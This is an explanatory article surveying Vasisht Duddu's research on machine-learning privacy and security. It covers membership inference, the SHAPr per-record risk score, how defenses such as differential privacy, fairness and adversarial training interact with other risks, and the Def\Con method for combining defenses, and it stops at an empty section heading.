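# Vasisht Duddu's research on how machine-learning defenses affect other risks

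## Duddu's career and early measurements of privacy leakage

Vasisht Duddu is a computer scientist who works on the security, privacy and fairness of machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behavior from examples called training data. Duddu did doctoral research under N. Asokan in the Secure Systems Group at the University of Waterloo, Canada. Researchers have found many ways to attack such models or extract private data from them, and have mostly developed a separate defense for each. In the doctoral thesis *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, Duddu argues that this is not enough, because a model in real use faces several risks at once and a defense against one can reduce or increase another. Duddu calls this an unintended interaction. Two defenses can also conflict, meaning that at least one works less well when they are combined. The rest of the thesis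 deals with accountability, or how a company can prove claims about its model to a regulator.

Duddu studied electronics and communication engineering at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT-Delhi) from 2015 to 2019. Duddu's CV lists a 2018 internship at the National University of Singapore with Reza Shokri, lead author of the first membership inference attack on machine-learning models. It also lists a research post from 2020 to 2022 with Antoine Boutet at INRIA, the French national computing institute. Duddu earned a master's degree at Waterloo in 2022 and began the doctorate that September.

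In 2024, a survey of unintended interactions that Duddu wrote with Asokan and Sebastian Szyller of Intel Labs won a Distinguished Paper Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Training a model to resist tampered inputs, for example, also makes it easier to tell whose data it learned from, according to the University of Waterloo's *Vasisht Duddu, Sebastian Szyller and N. Asokan receive Distinguished Paper Award* (2024). MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, chose Duddu as one of its 39 Rising Stars for 2026 from more than 175 applicants. Duddu was then preparing to defend the thesis in the spring, according to the university's *Vasisht Duddu named MLCommons Rising Star for 2026* (2026). The university's repository now holds the thesis, but in June 2026 Duddu's home page still listed Duddu as a doctoral student and mentioned no later post.

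### Risks and defenses

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its discharge records to predict which procedure a patient needs, and lets outside clinics send it queries. The main risks are these:

| Risk | What happens to the hospital |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Someone alters an input slightly and the model gets it wrong |
| Poisoning | Someone plants bad records in the training data, perhaps to install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answer |
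| Model theft | A competitor copies the model, for instance by sending it many queries |
| Membership inference | An outsider works out that a given patient's record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | An outsider works out a patient's race or sex from the model's behavior |
| Distribution inference | An outsider works out an overall property of the data, such as the share of women |
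| Data reconstruction | An outsider recovers whole inputs or training records |
| Unfairness | The model makes more mistakes for one race or sex than for another |

The hospital can defend against evasion with adversarial training, which alters training inputs so that the model learns to resist such changes. Outlier removal, which drops unusual records before training, defends against poisoning. Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner recognize a stolen copy of the model. A watermark is a hidden behavior that the owner trains into the model, while a fingerprint is an identifying trait that the owner reads from the finished model without retraining it. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the model, usually by adding noise during training, and is the main principled defense against membership inference. Group fairness requires the model to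 behave similarly across groups such as sexes or races. Explanations score how much each input feature counted toward a prediction, which makes the model's decisions easier to check.

Much of the privacy leakage comes from overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. It memorizes a patient's record when its prediction for that patient depends on the record having been in the training data. Either one helps an attacker, because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

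### Attacks on graphs and small networks

Duddu's earliest attack paper, *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018), showed that an attacker could infer a neural network's depth from the time it takes to produce an output, because its layers run one after another. The attacker could then use an automated search to build a substitute whose accuracy came within 5% of the original's.

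The work on training data began in 2020 with graphs. A graph is a network of nodes and links, such as people and their friendships, and a graph embedding turns each node into a short list of numbers that preserves its place in the network. Organizations sometimes release embeddings to save storage, without considering what they reveal. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) first tried membership inference on three citation networks of scientific papers (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed). Their simplest attacker sees only the model's predictions and guesses "member" whenever the highest confidence passes a threshold. It was right 78% of the time on Cora, 64% on Citeseer and 61% on Pubmed, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A more elaborate attacker, who trains an imitation of the model (a shadow model) to learn how predictions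 differ between members and non-members, did worse, at 62%, 61% and 56%, though Duddu and colleagues had only enough data for one shadow model. With access to the embeddings themselves, an attacker beat guessing by 20% to 36% on Pubmed, depending on the type of network, but by only 4% to 7% on Cora.

Each model was trained on at most 140 labeled nodes, few enough to encourage overfitting. But overfitting did not fully explain the attack's success. When Duddu and colleagues added layers, which makes each node average over more of its neighbors, the gap between training and test accuracy widened, yet the attack got weaker.

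They also tried to rebuild the graph. An attacker who already holds part of a similar graph can train a decoder that turns embeddings back into links. Average precision was 0.72 on Cora, 0.78 on Citeseer and 0.95 on Pubmed. When guessing whether two particular nodes were linked, the attacker was right 91% of the time on Cora and 93% on Citeseer, but only 57% on Pubmed. The Pubmed result is odd, because the guesses come from the reconstructed graph and Pubmed had the best reconstruction. They tested attribute inference on two social networks and scored it by F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases found (1 is perfect). The attack scored 0.83 at guessing which of 18 locations a LastFM user came from. It scored only 0.61 at guessing a Facebook user's gender from three options, which is weak evidence of a leak.

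The same three researchers then studied how shrinking a network to fit a wearable device affects privacy. In *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems* (2020), they began with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning alone lowered both membership leakage and accuracy. Engineers normally retrain a pruned network to recover accuracy, but after moderate pruning and retraining, the network leaked more than the original. Duddu and colleagues suggest this happened because fewer weights had to hold the same information about the training data.

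Binarizing worked better for privacy. It restricts each weight and each intermediate result to +1 or −1, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it brought the attack close to a coin toss at a heavy price in accuracy. Duddu and colleagues recovered part of the loss by training the binary network to imitate a full-precision one, a step known as distillation:

| Network | Version | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
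|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | Full precision | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| NiN | Binary | 78.7% | 51.8% |
| NiN | Binary, distilled | 83.5% | 53.9% |
| AlexNet | Full precision | 80.3% | 60.4% |
| AlexNet | Binary | 66.8% | 51.4% |
| AlexNet | Binary, distilled | 73.5% | 51.9% |

They call the result comparable to differential privacy, which is generous for AlexNet. The differentially private AlexNet kept 79.3% test accuracy and held the attack to 52.8% accuracy. The binarized version was almost six points less accurate and lowered the attack's accuracy by only one more point, though binarizing also made the network up to 32 times smaller. The privacy figures all come from a single attack, which uses a confidence threshold.

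### SHAPr, a risk score for each record

Both 2020 papers reported attack accuracy averaged over many records. The hospital cannot learn from an average which patients are exposed, and the average changes with the choice of attack. In *SHAPr*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021) wanted a score for each record that did not depend on any particular attack. The work remains a technical report, and Duddu's publication list associates it with the 2022 master's thesis.

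Their starting point was memorization itself. One can measure it by training the model with a record and again without it, then comparing how often each version gets that record right. Doing this for every record means retraining the model thousands of times. SHAPr uses the Shapley value instead, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the players. Here the players are the *n* training records in the dataset *D*, and the result *U(S)* is the test accuracy of a model trained on a subset *S* of them. The value of record *i* is

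$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr]$$

In words: take every subset of the other records, see how much accuracy changes when record *i* joins, and average the changes so that each size of subset counts equally. The number of subsets doubles with each added record, so nobody computes this directly on real data. Duddu and colleagues took a shortcut from earlier work on pricing data, in which a nearest-neighbor classifier stands in for the model. They run all the training records and one test record through the finished model and sort the training records by how close their outputs lie to the test record's output. The stand-in classifier scores the share of the *K* nearest records that carry the right label (they set *K* to 5). Write *m* = 1 for a training record whose label matches the test record's and *m* = 0 otherwise.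 The scores then follow one by one, starting from the farthest record:

$$\phi_n=\frac{m_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{m_i-m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

An example with *K* = 1 has three training patients and one test patient, who needed surgery. Patient A is closest to the test patient and had surgery, B is next closest and did not, and C is farthest and did.

- C, the farthest, gets 1/3.
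- B gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.
- A gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6.

The three scores add up to 1, the full accuracy on this test patient. The original formula gives the same scores. B, for example, changes the prediction only when it joins C alone, where it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and that case has a weight of 1/6. Each record's final SHAPr score is the sum of its scores over all test patients. Duddu and colleagues interpret a positive score as exposure to membership inference and zero as no risk. They interpret a negative score as low risk because, they argue, a badly learned record looks to an attacker like one the model never saw.

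This procedure never retrains the hospital's model. It measures how useful a record's output is to a different, simpler classifier as a proxy for memorization, so the link to privacy needed testing. Duddu and colleagues tested this link on ten datasets: location check-ins, shopping histories, Texas hospital discharges, two sets of handwritten digits, photographs of clothing and of flowers, medical visits, credit records and the US census. They compared SHAPr's flags with the records that real attacks identified, and compared both with an earlier risk score by Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal.

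On most datasets, the older score agreed better than SHAPr with an attack built on the uncertainty of predictions, but the older score uses that attack's features. The newer likelihood-ratio attack compares a record's loss (the model's error on it) with the losses typical of members and of non-members. SHAPr agreed with this attack better than the older score did on most datasets, and about equally well on the rest. Its F1 was 0.87 on the Texas hospital data and 0.76 on the census, compared with 0.69 and 0.16 for the older score. On every dataset, SHAPr also flagged at least 89% of the records that this attack identified, though a rule that flagged every record would catch 100%. On the credit data, SHAPr's F1 of 0.64 and 99% catch rate imply that more than half of its flags fell on records the attack did not identify. Duddu and colleagues accept false alarms as erring on the safe side.

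Scoring with SHAPr took from about two minutes for 1,000 check-in records to 92 minutes for 10,000 Texas hospital records. For a sample of 100 records, SHAPr took 35 seconds, while retraining without each record in turn took an hour. On the credit data, the uncertainty attack was right 67% of the time for women and 56% for men, and women's average SHAPr scores were also higher.

To test deletion as a defense, Duddu and colleagues removed up to half of the records from three datasets, highest risk scores first, and retrained the models. The scores of the remaining records rose and fell with no consistent trend, probably because the new model relies on records that mattered less before. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, later used the same nearest-neighbor method and saw the same effect, with unimportant records becoming important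 once the important ones were gone. Deleting the records of a hospital's most exposed patients may therefore expose other patients.

Results from Wen and colleagues also support the main idea behind SHAPr. On CIFAR-10, a membership inference attack that wrongly labeled 1% of non-members as members detected high-value records about ten times as often as low-value ones. They saw no clear difference between the two groups for attribute inference or data reconstruction, so a SHAPr score should not be used as a general measure of privacy.

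The weak point is the negative scores. Duddu and colleagues themselves describe an exception: a model has to memorize backdoor records, including those an owner plants as a watermark, and yet such records hurt accuracy and score low. They consider this harmless, because an owner knows which records it planted and owes no protection to an intruder's. Newer work suggests that the problem goes beyond backdoors. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out the exact case of linear regression. The signal an attacker can use there is the rise in a record's loss when the model trains without it, and to a first approximation this equals

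$$\frac{2\varepsilon^2 h}{n-p}$$

where *ε* is how far the record departs from the true trend, *h* how unusual its features are, *n* the number of records and *p* the number of features. The most exposed records are therefore outliers that the model fits poorly, which SHAPr would tend to call safe. A hard record may look like a non-member to an attacker who applies one threshold to everybody. An attacker who has estimated how the model would treat that record with and without training on it is much harder to fool.

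Dorseuil and colleagues turned the formula into a score that needs only one trained model. They compared it with a likelihood-ratio attack that used 200 shadow models. The score's top 5% contained about 63% of the 1% of records most exposed to the attack on CIFAR-10 and 90% on a set of blood-cell images, but under 10% for one language model. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) instead track how much each record's loss changes during training, because they expect outliers to take longer to learn. The likelihood-ratio attack could identify 92% of the 250 CIFAR-10 records they ranked highest. Neither group's main experiments include SHAPr, so nobody has shown in a direct comparison that it does worse. But there is better evidence that the newer scores can pick out the few most exposed patients.

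Estimates of membership inference risk are themselves uncertain. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) shows that a common way of training shadow models, by drawing their data from one finite pool, inflates the estimated risk of individual records. Nearest-neighbor Shapley scores are also sensitive. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to work out who is in a dataset, so a hospital has good reason to keep them private.

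An attack that reliably beats guessing proves that the model leaks, whatever the reason, but not that the leak is serious. For membership inference on the hospital data, *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) plots the share of the attacker's guesses that are right against the share of members the attacker finds, and judges the risk extremely low even in the attacker's best case. It also notes that the most an attacker could learn from this data is whether someone had visited a hospital. A failed attack proves much less. The 51% and 52% figures for binary networks show only that the attacks tested did poorly on average, and an attack can average near chance while still identifying a few patients with near certainty. Researchers therefore now usually measure how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, as *Estimating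 Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains. Attacks also improve, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that its own tests, which rely on the older shadow-model attack, may understate the true leakage. Differential privacy can limit even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

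## Predicting how a defense changes other risks

A hospital that trains its model with differential privacy lowers the risk of membership inference, but the model may become easier to fool with altered inputs and make more mistakes for minority patients. Researchers had reported many such side effects by 2023, but usually for one defense or one risk at a time. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) collected these findings in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), the survey that won the 2024 award, and proposed a common cause. They paired seven defenses with eight risks and found that nobody had studied 14 of the 56 combinations.

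Duddu and his coauthors conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie the interactions between defenses and other risks. Attacks tend to exploit one or the other, and effective defenses tend to induce, reduce or rely on at least one of them.

### Memorization and the factors behind it

Overfitting describes a whole model, while memorization describes a single record. For record *i*, with features *x<sub>i</sub>* and correct label *y<sub>i</sub>*, the survey defines memorization as

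$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S\setminus z_i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where *A* is the training procedure, *S* the training data and *z<sub>i</sub>* the record itself. Training involves chance, so each probability is the share of training runs that produce a model *f* with the right answer. Suppose the model gets an unusual patient's procedure right in 95% of runs that include the patient's record and in 20% of runs that leave it out. The memorization score is then 0.75.

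Overfitting and memorization can each occur without the other. Duddu and colleagues showed this with a tiny network on artificial data. When they added noise only to the test data, the network overfitted but memorized nothing, because every training record lay far from the decision boundary (the line where the model switches its answer) and removing any one of them had no effect. When they moved training records of different classes close together, the network memorized some of them with no gap between training and test accuracy. They then set these cases aside, arguing that real models overfit and memorize at the same time.

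Most of the survey deals with factors that influence the two:

| Factor | Link to overfitting or memorization |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | More records mean less overfitting |
| Tail length | The more classes there are with few records, the more rare records the model memorizes |
| Number of input attributes | With more attributes, the model memorizes each one less |
| Priority of stable attributes | A model generalizes better if it relies on attributes that stay informative when the data changes |
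| Smoothness of the training objective | On a rough objective, training can settle on solutions shaped by a few hard records |
| Distinguishability of outputs | Uneven memorization makes outputs differ between datasets, between groups of people or between models |
| Distance to the decision boundary | Memorized records tend to lie close to it |
| Model capacity | More parameters leave more room to memorize |

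### The guideline, applied to adversarial training

For each defense and each risk, the survey gives arrows for the factors that earlier research had linked to it. An up arrow beside a defense means that the defense works better, or goes together with more of the factor. An up arrow beside a risk means that the risk grows with the factor. The guideline has four steps:

1. Find the factors that the defense and the risk share.
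2. Compare the two arrows for each factor. If they point the same way, the defense should raise the risk, and if they point opposite ways, it should lower it.
3. If the shared factors agree, accept their answer. If they disagree, use expert knowledge to choose the dominant factor.
4. Run an experiment to see whether the other factors change the result.

Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors:

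| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Tail length | ↓ | ↑ | Lower |
| Priority of stable attributes | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Distinguishability of members from non-members | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |
| Distance to the decision boundary | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Model capacity | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |

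Four of the six point to a lower risk. But experiments had found that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, so taking a simple majority vote leads to the wrong prediction.

The prediction then depends on the third step. In their conference slides, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) call smoothness, distinguishability and distance to the boundary "active" factors, because attacks exploit them directly. The rest are "passive" features of the data and model. Most of the passive factors can be discounted because the defense does not change them. Adversarial training, for example, works better with a large dataset, but it does not make the hospital's dataset any larger. The two active factors in this table, however, point to opposite changes in risk. According to the survey, most inference attacks rely on distinguishability, so the method gives that factor more weight and correctly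 predicts a higher risk.

However, this is a weak test of the guideline. A membership inference attack works by telling members from non-members, and the survey's up arrow for adversarial training comes from one of the studies that had already found the higher risk. The guideline explains a known result here, and an expert who did not know the result could have argued for either answer. Distance to the boundary points to the wrong answer in this case, although it is the factor that gives the right answer for group fairness and membership inference.

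Duddu and colleagues report that the guideline agrees with earlier findings in most cases, but they don't give a count. Of the 42 pairs with some earlier evidence or a close analogy, they list 11 that the guideline cannot settle. Most of these have too few shared factors. One is outlier removal and poisoning, even though outlier removal is meant to stop poisoning. Another is differential privacy and unfairness. Their shared factor is tail length, which counts rare classes, such as uncommon procedures, but patients in a rare class need not belong to a minority group.

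They also acknowledge that the arrows show correlation, not causation. The problem is clearest for explanations and fingerprints, which don't change the trained model. Publishing explanations can help an attacker see what a model has already memorized, but it can't make the model memorize more. This is why the conjecture includes "rely on" as well as "induce" and "reduce".

### Two predictions on census data

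Duddu and colleagues tested two of the 14 unstudied pairs, which they picked because they already had the code. Both tests used US census records and models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

The first pair was group fairness and data reconstruction. Their only shared factor is how far outputs differ between groups of people. Fairness reduces this difference and reconstruction relies on it, so the guideline predicts a lower risk of reconstruction. To make the model fair, Duddu and colleagues used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to infer race and sex from the model's predictions and trains the model to prevent this. For the attack, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the original inputs from the predictions. They measured the decoder's error as reconstruction loss, where a higher value means a less successful attack.

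With 10 input attributes, fairness raised the attacker's reconstruction loss from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, but cut the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 attributes the loss was 0.93 for both models, and with 30 it was 0.95 for the ordinary model and 0.94 for the fair one. Duddu and colleagues had expected the benefit to fade, because more attributes make reconstruction harder anyway. But the attacker had to recover at least ten values from a single output, and they don't report the loss for an attacker who ignores the model and guesses typical values, so it is hard to tell how much the ordinary model leaked.

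The second pair was explanations and distribution inference. The guideline predicts a higher risk, again from one shared factor, the distinguishability of outputs between datasets. The survey treats this factor as the same for both, but the match is loose. The evidence for explanations is that they differ between records inside and outside the training data, whereas distribution inference depends on whether outputs differ between models trained on populations with a different make-up.

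The attacker had to tell a model trained on 50% women from one trained on some other share, between 10% and 90%, using only the explanations. Three explanation methods all did better than a coin toss for most shares. Duddu and colleagues then fixed the other share at 10% and varied the number of attributes and the size of the model. The attack's accuracy was as follows:

| Attributes | Model parameters | IntegratedGradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
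|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 0.7 million | 81.1% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| 25 | about 0.7 million | 66.1% | 73.6% | 59.4% |
| 35 | about 0.7 million | 50.4% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| 42 | 5,762 | 47.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| 42 | 44,162 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 62.4% |
| 42 | 274,434 | 62.6% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| 42 | 733,314 | 69.9% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

Larger models leaked more. Models of all four sizes had similar test accuracy and fitted the training data almost perfectly, so overfitting does not explain the difference. Duddu and colleagues attribute it to memorization, but they did not calculate the memorization score in either experiment.

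The effect of the number of attributes is less clear. As predicted, the attack got weaker when the number rose from 15 to 35. But the test of model size appears, from its parameter counts, to have used all 42 attributes, and the largest model leaked far more in that test than it did with 35. Either the trend does not continue past 35 attributes or something else differed between the two sets of runs. The survey does not discuss this discrepancy.

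Random guessing was the only baseline. Someone who can read a model's explanations can normally read its predictions too, and the predictions may already reveal the share of women. The test shows that explanations leak this information, but not that publishing them adds to the risk.

### When fairness protects race and sex

The evidence is stronger for group fairness and attribute inference, where there is a proof. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) considered an attacker who sees only a model's output for a person and tries to infer their race or sex. They scored the attacker by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so always guessing the larger group scores only 50%.

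Suppose the hospital's model answers yes or no to surgery. Write *Ŷ* = 1 for a yes, and *S* = 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. An attacker who sees only the answer has four possible strategies: always guess "man", always guess "woman", guess "man" on a yes, or guess "man" on a no. The first two score 50%. The better of the other two scores

$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1+\bigl|P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)\bigr|\Bigr)$$

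If the model recommends surgery for 60% of men and 40% of women, the attacker can infer a patient's sex with up to 60% accuracy. No attacker of this kind can do better than random guessing if the model satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it recommends surgery equally often for both. Demographic parity is one of several definitions of group fairness. For models that output a score instead of a yes or no, Aalmoes and colleagues similarly proved that the attack is reduced to guessing if and only if the score is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute.

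Equalized odds, another common definition of group fairness, is not enough to hide sex from the attacker. It requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates for both groups. If men need surgery more often, an accurate model can meet this requirement and still recommend surgery to a larger share of men, so its recommendations reveal some information about sex. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, reoffending rates differed by 27 percentage points between the sexes. A perfect predictor on this data would satisfy equalized odds and still let the attacker reach 63.5%. The survey has only one entry for group fairness, and its evidence that fairness makes membership inference easier is based on equalized odds. Duddu and colleagues say it is unclear whether demographic parity would have the same effect.

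Aalmoes and colleagues tested the theory on census, criminal justice, medical and face-image data. Against ordinary models that output scores, their attack's balanced accuracy ranged from 57% to 79%. Adversarial debiasing brought it close to 50% on all four datasets. For models that output only yes or no, a method that enforces demographic parity during training did the same, although on the medical data the attack's balanced accuracy was already only 53% to 55% without it. This method also lowered the model's accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data. A hospital that already accepts this loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness gets the privacy benefit without any further loss.

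Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, reached the opposite conclusion for a better-informed attacker. Their attacker knows everything about the people in the training data except one sensitive attribute, as well as the model's predictions for them. The attacker first guesses the missing attribute for everyone. If these guesses would make the model look unfair, some must be wrong, so the attacker changes the least certain ones until the fairness rule holds. On income data from Texas, this raised the attacker's accuracy at guessing race from 71.5% to 76.4%. The gain was larger when the fairness rule was stricter.

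Aalmoes and colleagues and the survey play down this result because they say the attacker must know which fairness algorithm the hospital used. But the attack by Ferry and colleagues needs only the fairness rule, which the attacker can estimate. With an estimated rule, accuracy on the Texas data was still 75.4%. The more demanding assumption is that the attacker has the rest of the training data. The two results are compatible, because under demographic parity a single yes-or-no answer reveals nothing about a patient's sex, but a guarantee of fairness across the whole dataset helps an attacker who already has most of it. Whether fairness reduces attribute inference therefore depends on what the attacker knows, which the guideline's arrows don't show.

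The slides give two more cases. Differential privacy lowers the risk of distribution inference, unless the attacker knows about it and trains shadow models with differential privacy too. Adversarial training makes a model easier to steal but makes it harder to falsely claim that an independent model is a stolen copy.

### What explanations reveal about race and sex

The *SoK* entry for explanations and attribute inference is based on one earlier paper, *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022). Duddu and Boutet used four datasets to train an attack model to guess race and sex from explanations alone. When the target model's inputs included race and sex, the attack's average F1 was about 0.92 for race and between 0.80 and 0.91 for sex, depending on the explanation method. An attack that used predictions instead averaged about 0.85 for race and 0.79 for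 sex.

A careful hospital would withhold race and sex from the model. In that setting, attacks using explanations scored 0.82 to 0.84 for race and 0.74 to 0.79 for sex, while attacks using only predictions averaged 0.83 and 0.79. Giving the attacker both explanations and predictions did not help. Duddu and Boutet conclude that attacks using explanations are stronger whether or not the model uses race and sex as inputs, but their averages support this only when it does.

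An attack can also get a high F1 score by always guessing the majority. In the version of the census data that Aalmoes and colleagues used, 90% of people are white, so guessing that everyone is white would give an F1 score of 0.95. With race withheld, the explanation attack scored 0.92 to 0.94 on census data. Aalmoes and colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy.

### Newer evidence on the conjecture

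Nobody has yet tested the conjecture as a whole. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library that grew out of the survey, notes that the factors still lack a comprehensive evaluation. The Secure Systems Group's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (June 2026) still called the idea a conjecture, but described overfitting and memorization as the "primary causes" of interactions, whereas the survey had called them potential causes.

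Other recent work suggests that the two causes need separate treatment. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) studies training records that remain exposed even when a model does not overfit, much like the case that Duddu and colleagues produced with artificial data and then set aside. It is also unclear whether reducing overfitting reduces memorization. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) contrasts two earlier studies. One found that memorization starts early in training and that standard remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early, do not prevent it. The other found that such remedies could protect privacy while losing less accuracy than differential privacy. The first study had not searched for the best settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a hospital should not take a small gap between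 training and test accuracy as a sign that its patients' records are safe.

The survey is mainly about classifiers, models that choose among fixed answers. Its memorization score depends on whether a model gets a label right, while a language model that has memorized a record may repeat it word for word. Duddu and colleagues expect the framework to extend to language models, with dataset size and capacity among the relevant factors, but they did not test this. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) measures interactions in language models. It covers nine dimensions of safety, fairness and privacy and four kinds of defense: alignment training, unlearning (making a model forget chosen data), model editing and differential privacy. It also evaluates 14 publicly available models that already have defenses. Several of these defenses have no counterpart among the seven defenses in the survey, so the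 guideline has no arrows for them yet.

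## Testing combinations of defenses and of attacks

The survey's guideline predicts how one defense changes one risk. A hospital that wants its model to resist altered inputs, protect patients' records and carry a watermark needs several defenses that work together. Testing this by experiment means training new models for every combination. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposed Def\Con, a quick check that needs no training. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

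Def\Con refines a simpler rule from earlier work, which allows one defense at each of three stages: before training (by changing the data), during training, and after training (by changing the finished model, its inputs or its outputs). The simpler rule can be wrong because a later defense can undo one from an earlier stage, and two defenses at the same stage can be compatible.

### Def\Con's four questions

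The user takes two defenses in the order in which they would apply them, and answers up to four questions:

1. Do both defenses act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defense make global changes, meaning changes to the whole model or to every training record? If so, it overrides the earlier defense and the two conflict. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
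3. Does the earlier defense rely on a risk? If not, the two are compatible. If so, go to question 4.
4. Does the later defense reduce that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

Suppose the hospital puts a backdoor watermark in its training data and then uses adversarial training. The two defenses act at different stages, so the user skips to question 3. The watermark relies on a backdoor, which is normally an attack, and adversarial training weakens backdoors as a side effect. Def\Con therefore predicts a conflict, which Szyller and Asokan had already found by experiment in 2023.

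If the hospital publishes explanations instead of using adversarial training, the first answers stay the same. But explanations don't change the backdoor, so Def\Con predicts that the two defenses are compatible. When Duddu and colleagues tested this pair, the model still gave the watermark's response on more than 99.9% of marked images.

Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defenses pair by pair, and one conflicting pair rules out the whole combination. If several defenses share a stage, the user tries every order, discards any order that contains a conflict, and treats a surviving sequence as a single defense when checking it against the next stage. The method assumes that every conflict shows up in some pair.

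### How well the predictions did

Duddu and colleagues chose eleven defenses: adversarial training, differential privacy, group fairness, explanations, a fingerprint, three model watermarks, a dataset watermark, and two ways of removing backdoors (fine-tuning the model on clean data and pruning it). They left out pairs of defenses with the same purpose, pairs that earlier papers had tested, and the ten pairs in which both defenses act during training.

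They tested 30 new pairs of defenses on two image datasets, one of clothing and one of faces that the model sorts by age. They ran each test five times. They counted a pair as a conflict if, on either dataset, either defense did worse than it did alone.

Duddu and colleagues scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible pairs and on conflicts. Def\Con correctly predicted 27 of the 30 new pairs (90%), including all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, so its balanced accuracy was 81%. They then found settings that removed one of the conflicts it had missed, which raised the figure to 86%.

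| Test | Method | Compatible pairs right | Conflicts right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs from earlier papers | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 pairs from earlier papers | One defense per stage | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new pairs, after tuning | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| 30 new pairs | One defense per stage | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

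The simple rule is a weak baseline because it missed every conflict. Someone who always answered "compatible" would get 22 of the 30 new pairs right and score 50%. Def\Con caught five conflicts that this person would miss, all between a watermark that relies on a backdoor and a later defense that removes backdoors. The three conflicts from earlier papers also involve backdoor watermarks, and Duddu and colleagues had used earlier papers to refine the method. Def\Con predicted no conflicts at question 2 for any tested pair, so there is no evidence yet on whether a global change overrides an earlier defense at the same stage.

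All three wrong predictions on the new pairs were conflicts that Def\Con had called compatible:

- Adversarial training followed by pruning. The model's accuracy on altered inputs fell from 77% to 46% on clothing and from 37% to zero on faces. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters store both the backdoor and what the model learned from adversarial training, so pruning removes both.
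- Group fairness followed by a fingerprint. The fingerprint no longer identified the model, perhaps because fairness training had moved the decision boundary on which it depends.
- A dataset watermark followed by a watermark in the model's answers. On faces, the second watermark's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. One of 18 settings brought it back to 70%, which Duddu and colleagues accepted as similar to 78% because results varied so much between runs.

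Def\Con's one error on the eight earlier pairs was in the opposite direction. It predicted that differential privacy would suppress a dataset watermark, but the watermark survived in the earlier experiment. That watermark used subtle alterations instead of a backdoor, so whether two defenses work together can depend on which version of a defense the hospital uses.

Duddu and colleagues also tested six combinations of three defenses and concluded that Def\Con works for more than two, but the evidence is thin. They chose only combinations that Def\Con had predicted to be compatible, so the test could not show whether it detects conflicts among three. When they combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the answers, the error of the explanations on clothing was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone. In another combination, the clothing results for pruning are identical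 to those for fine-tuning, including the variation between runs, which looks like a copying mistake. Three of the six combinations included group fairness and were tested only on faces.

### Landseer, an outside test

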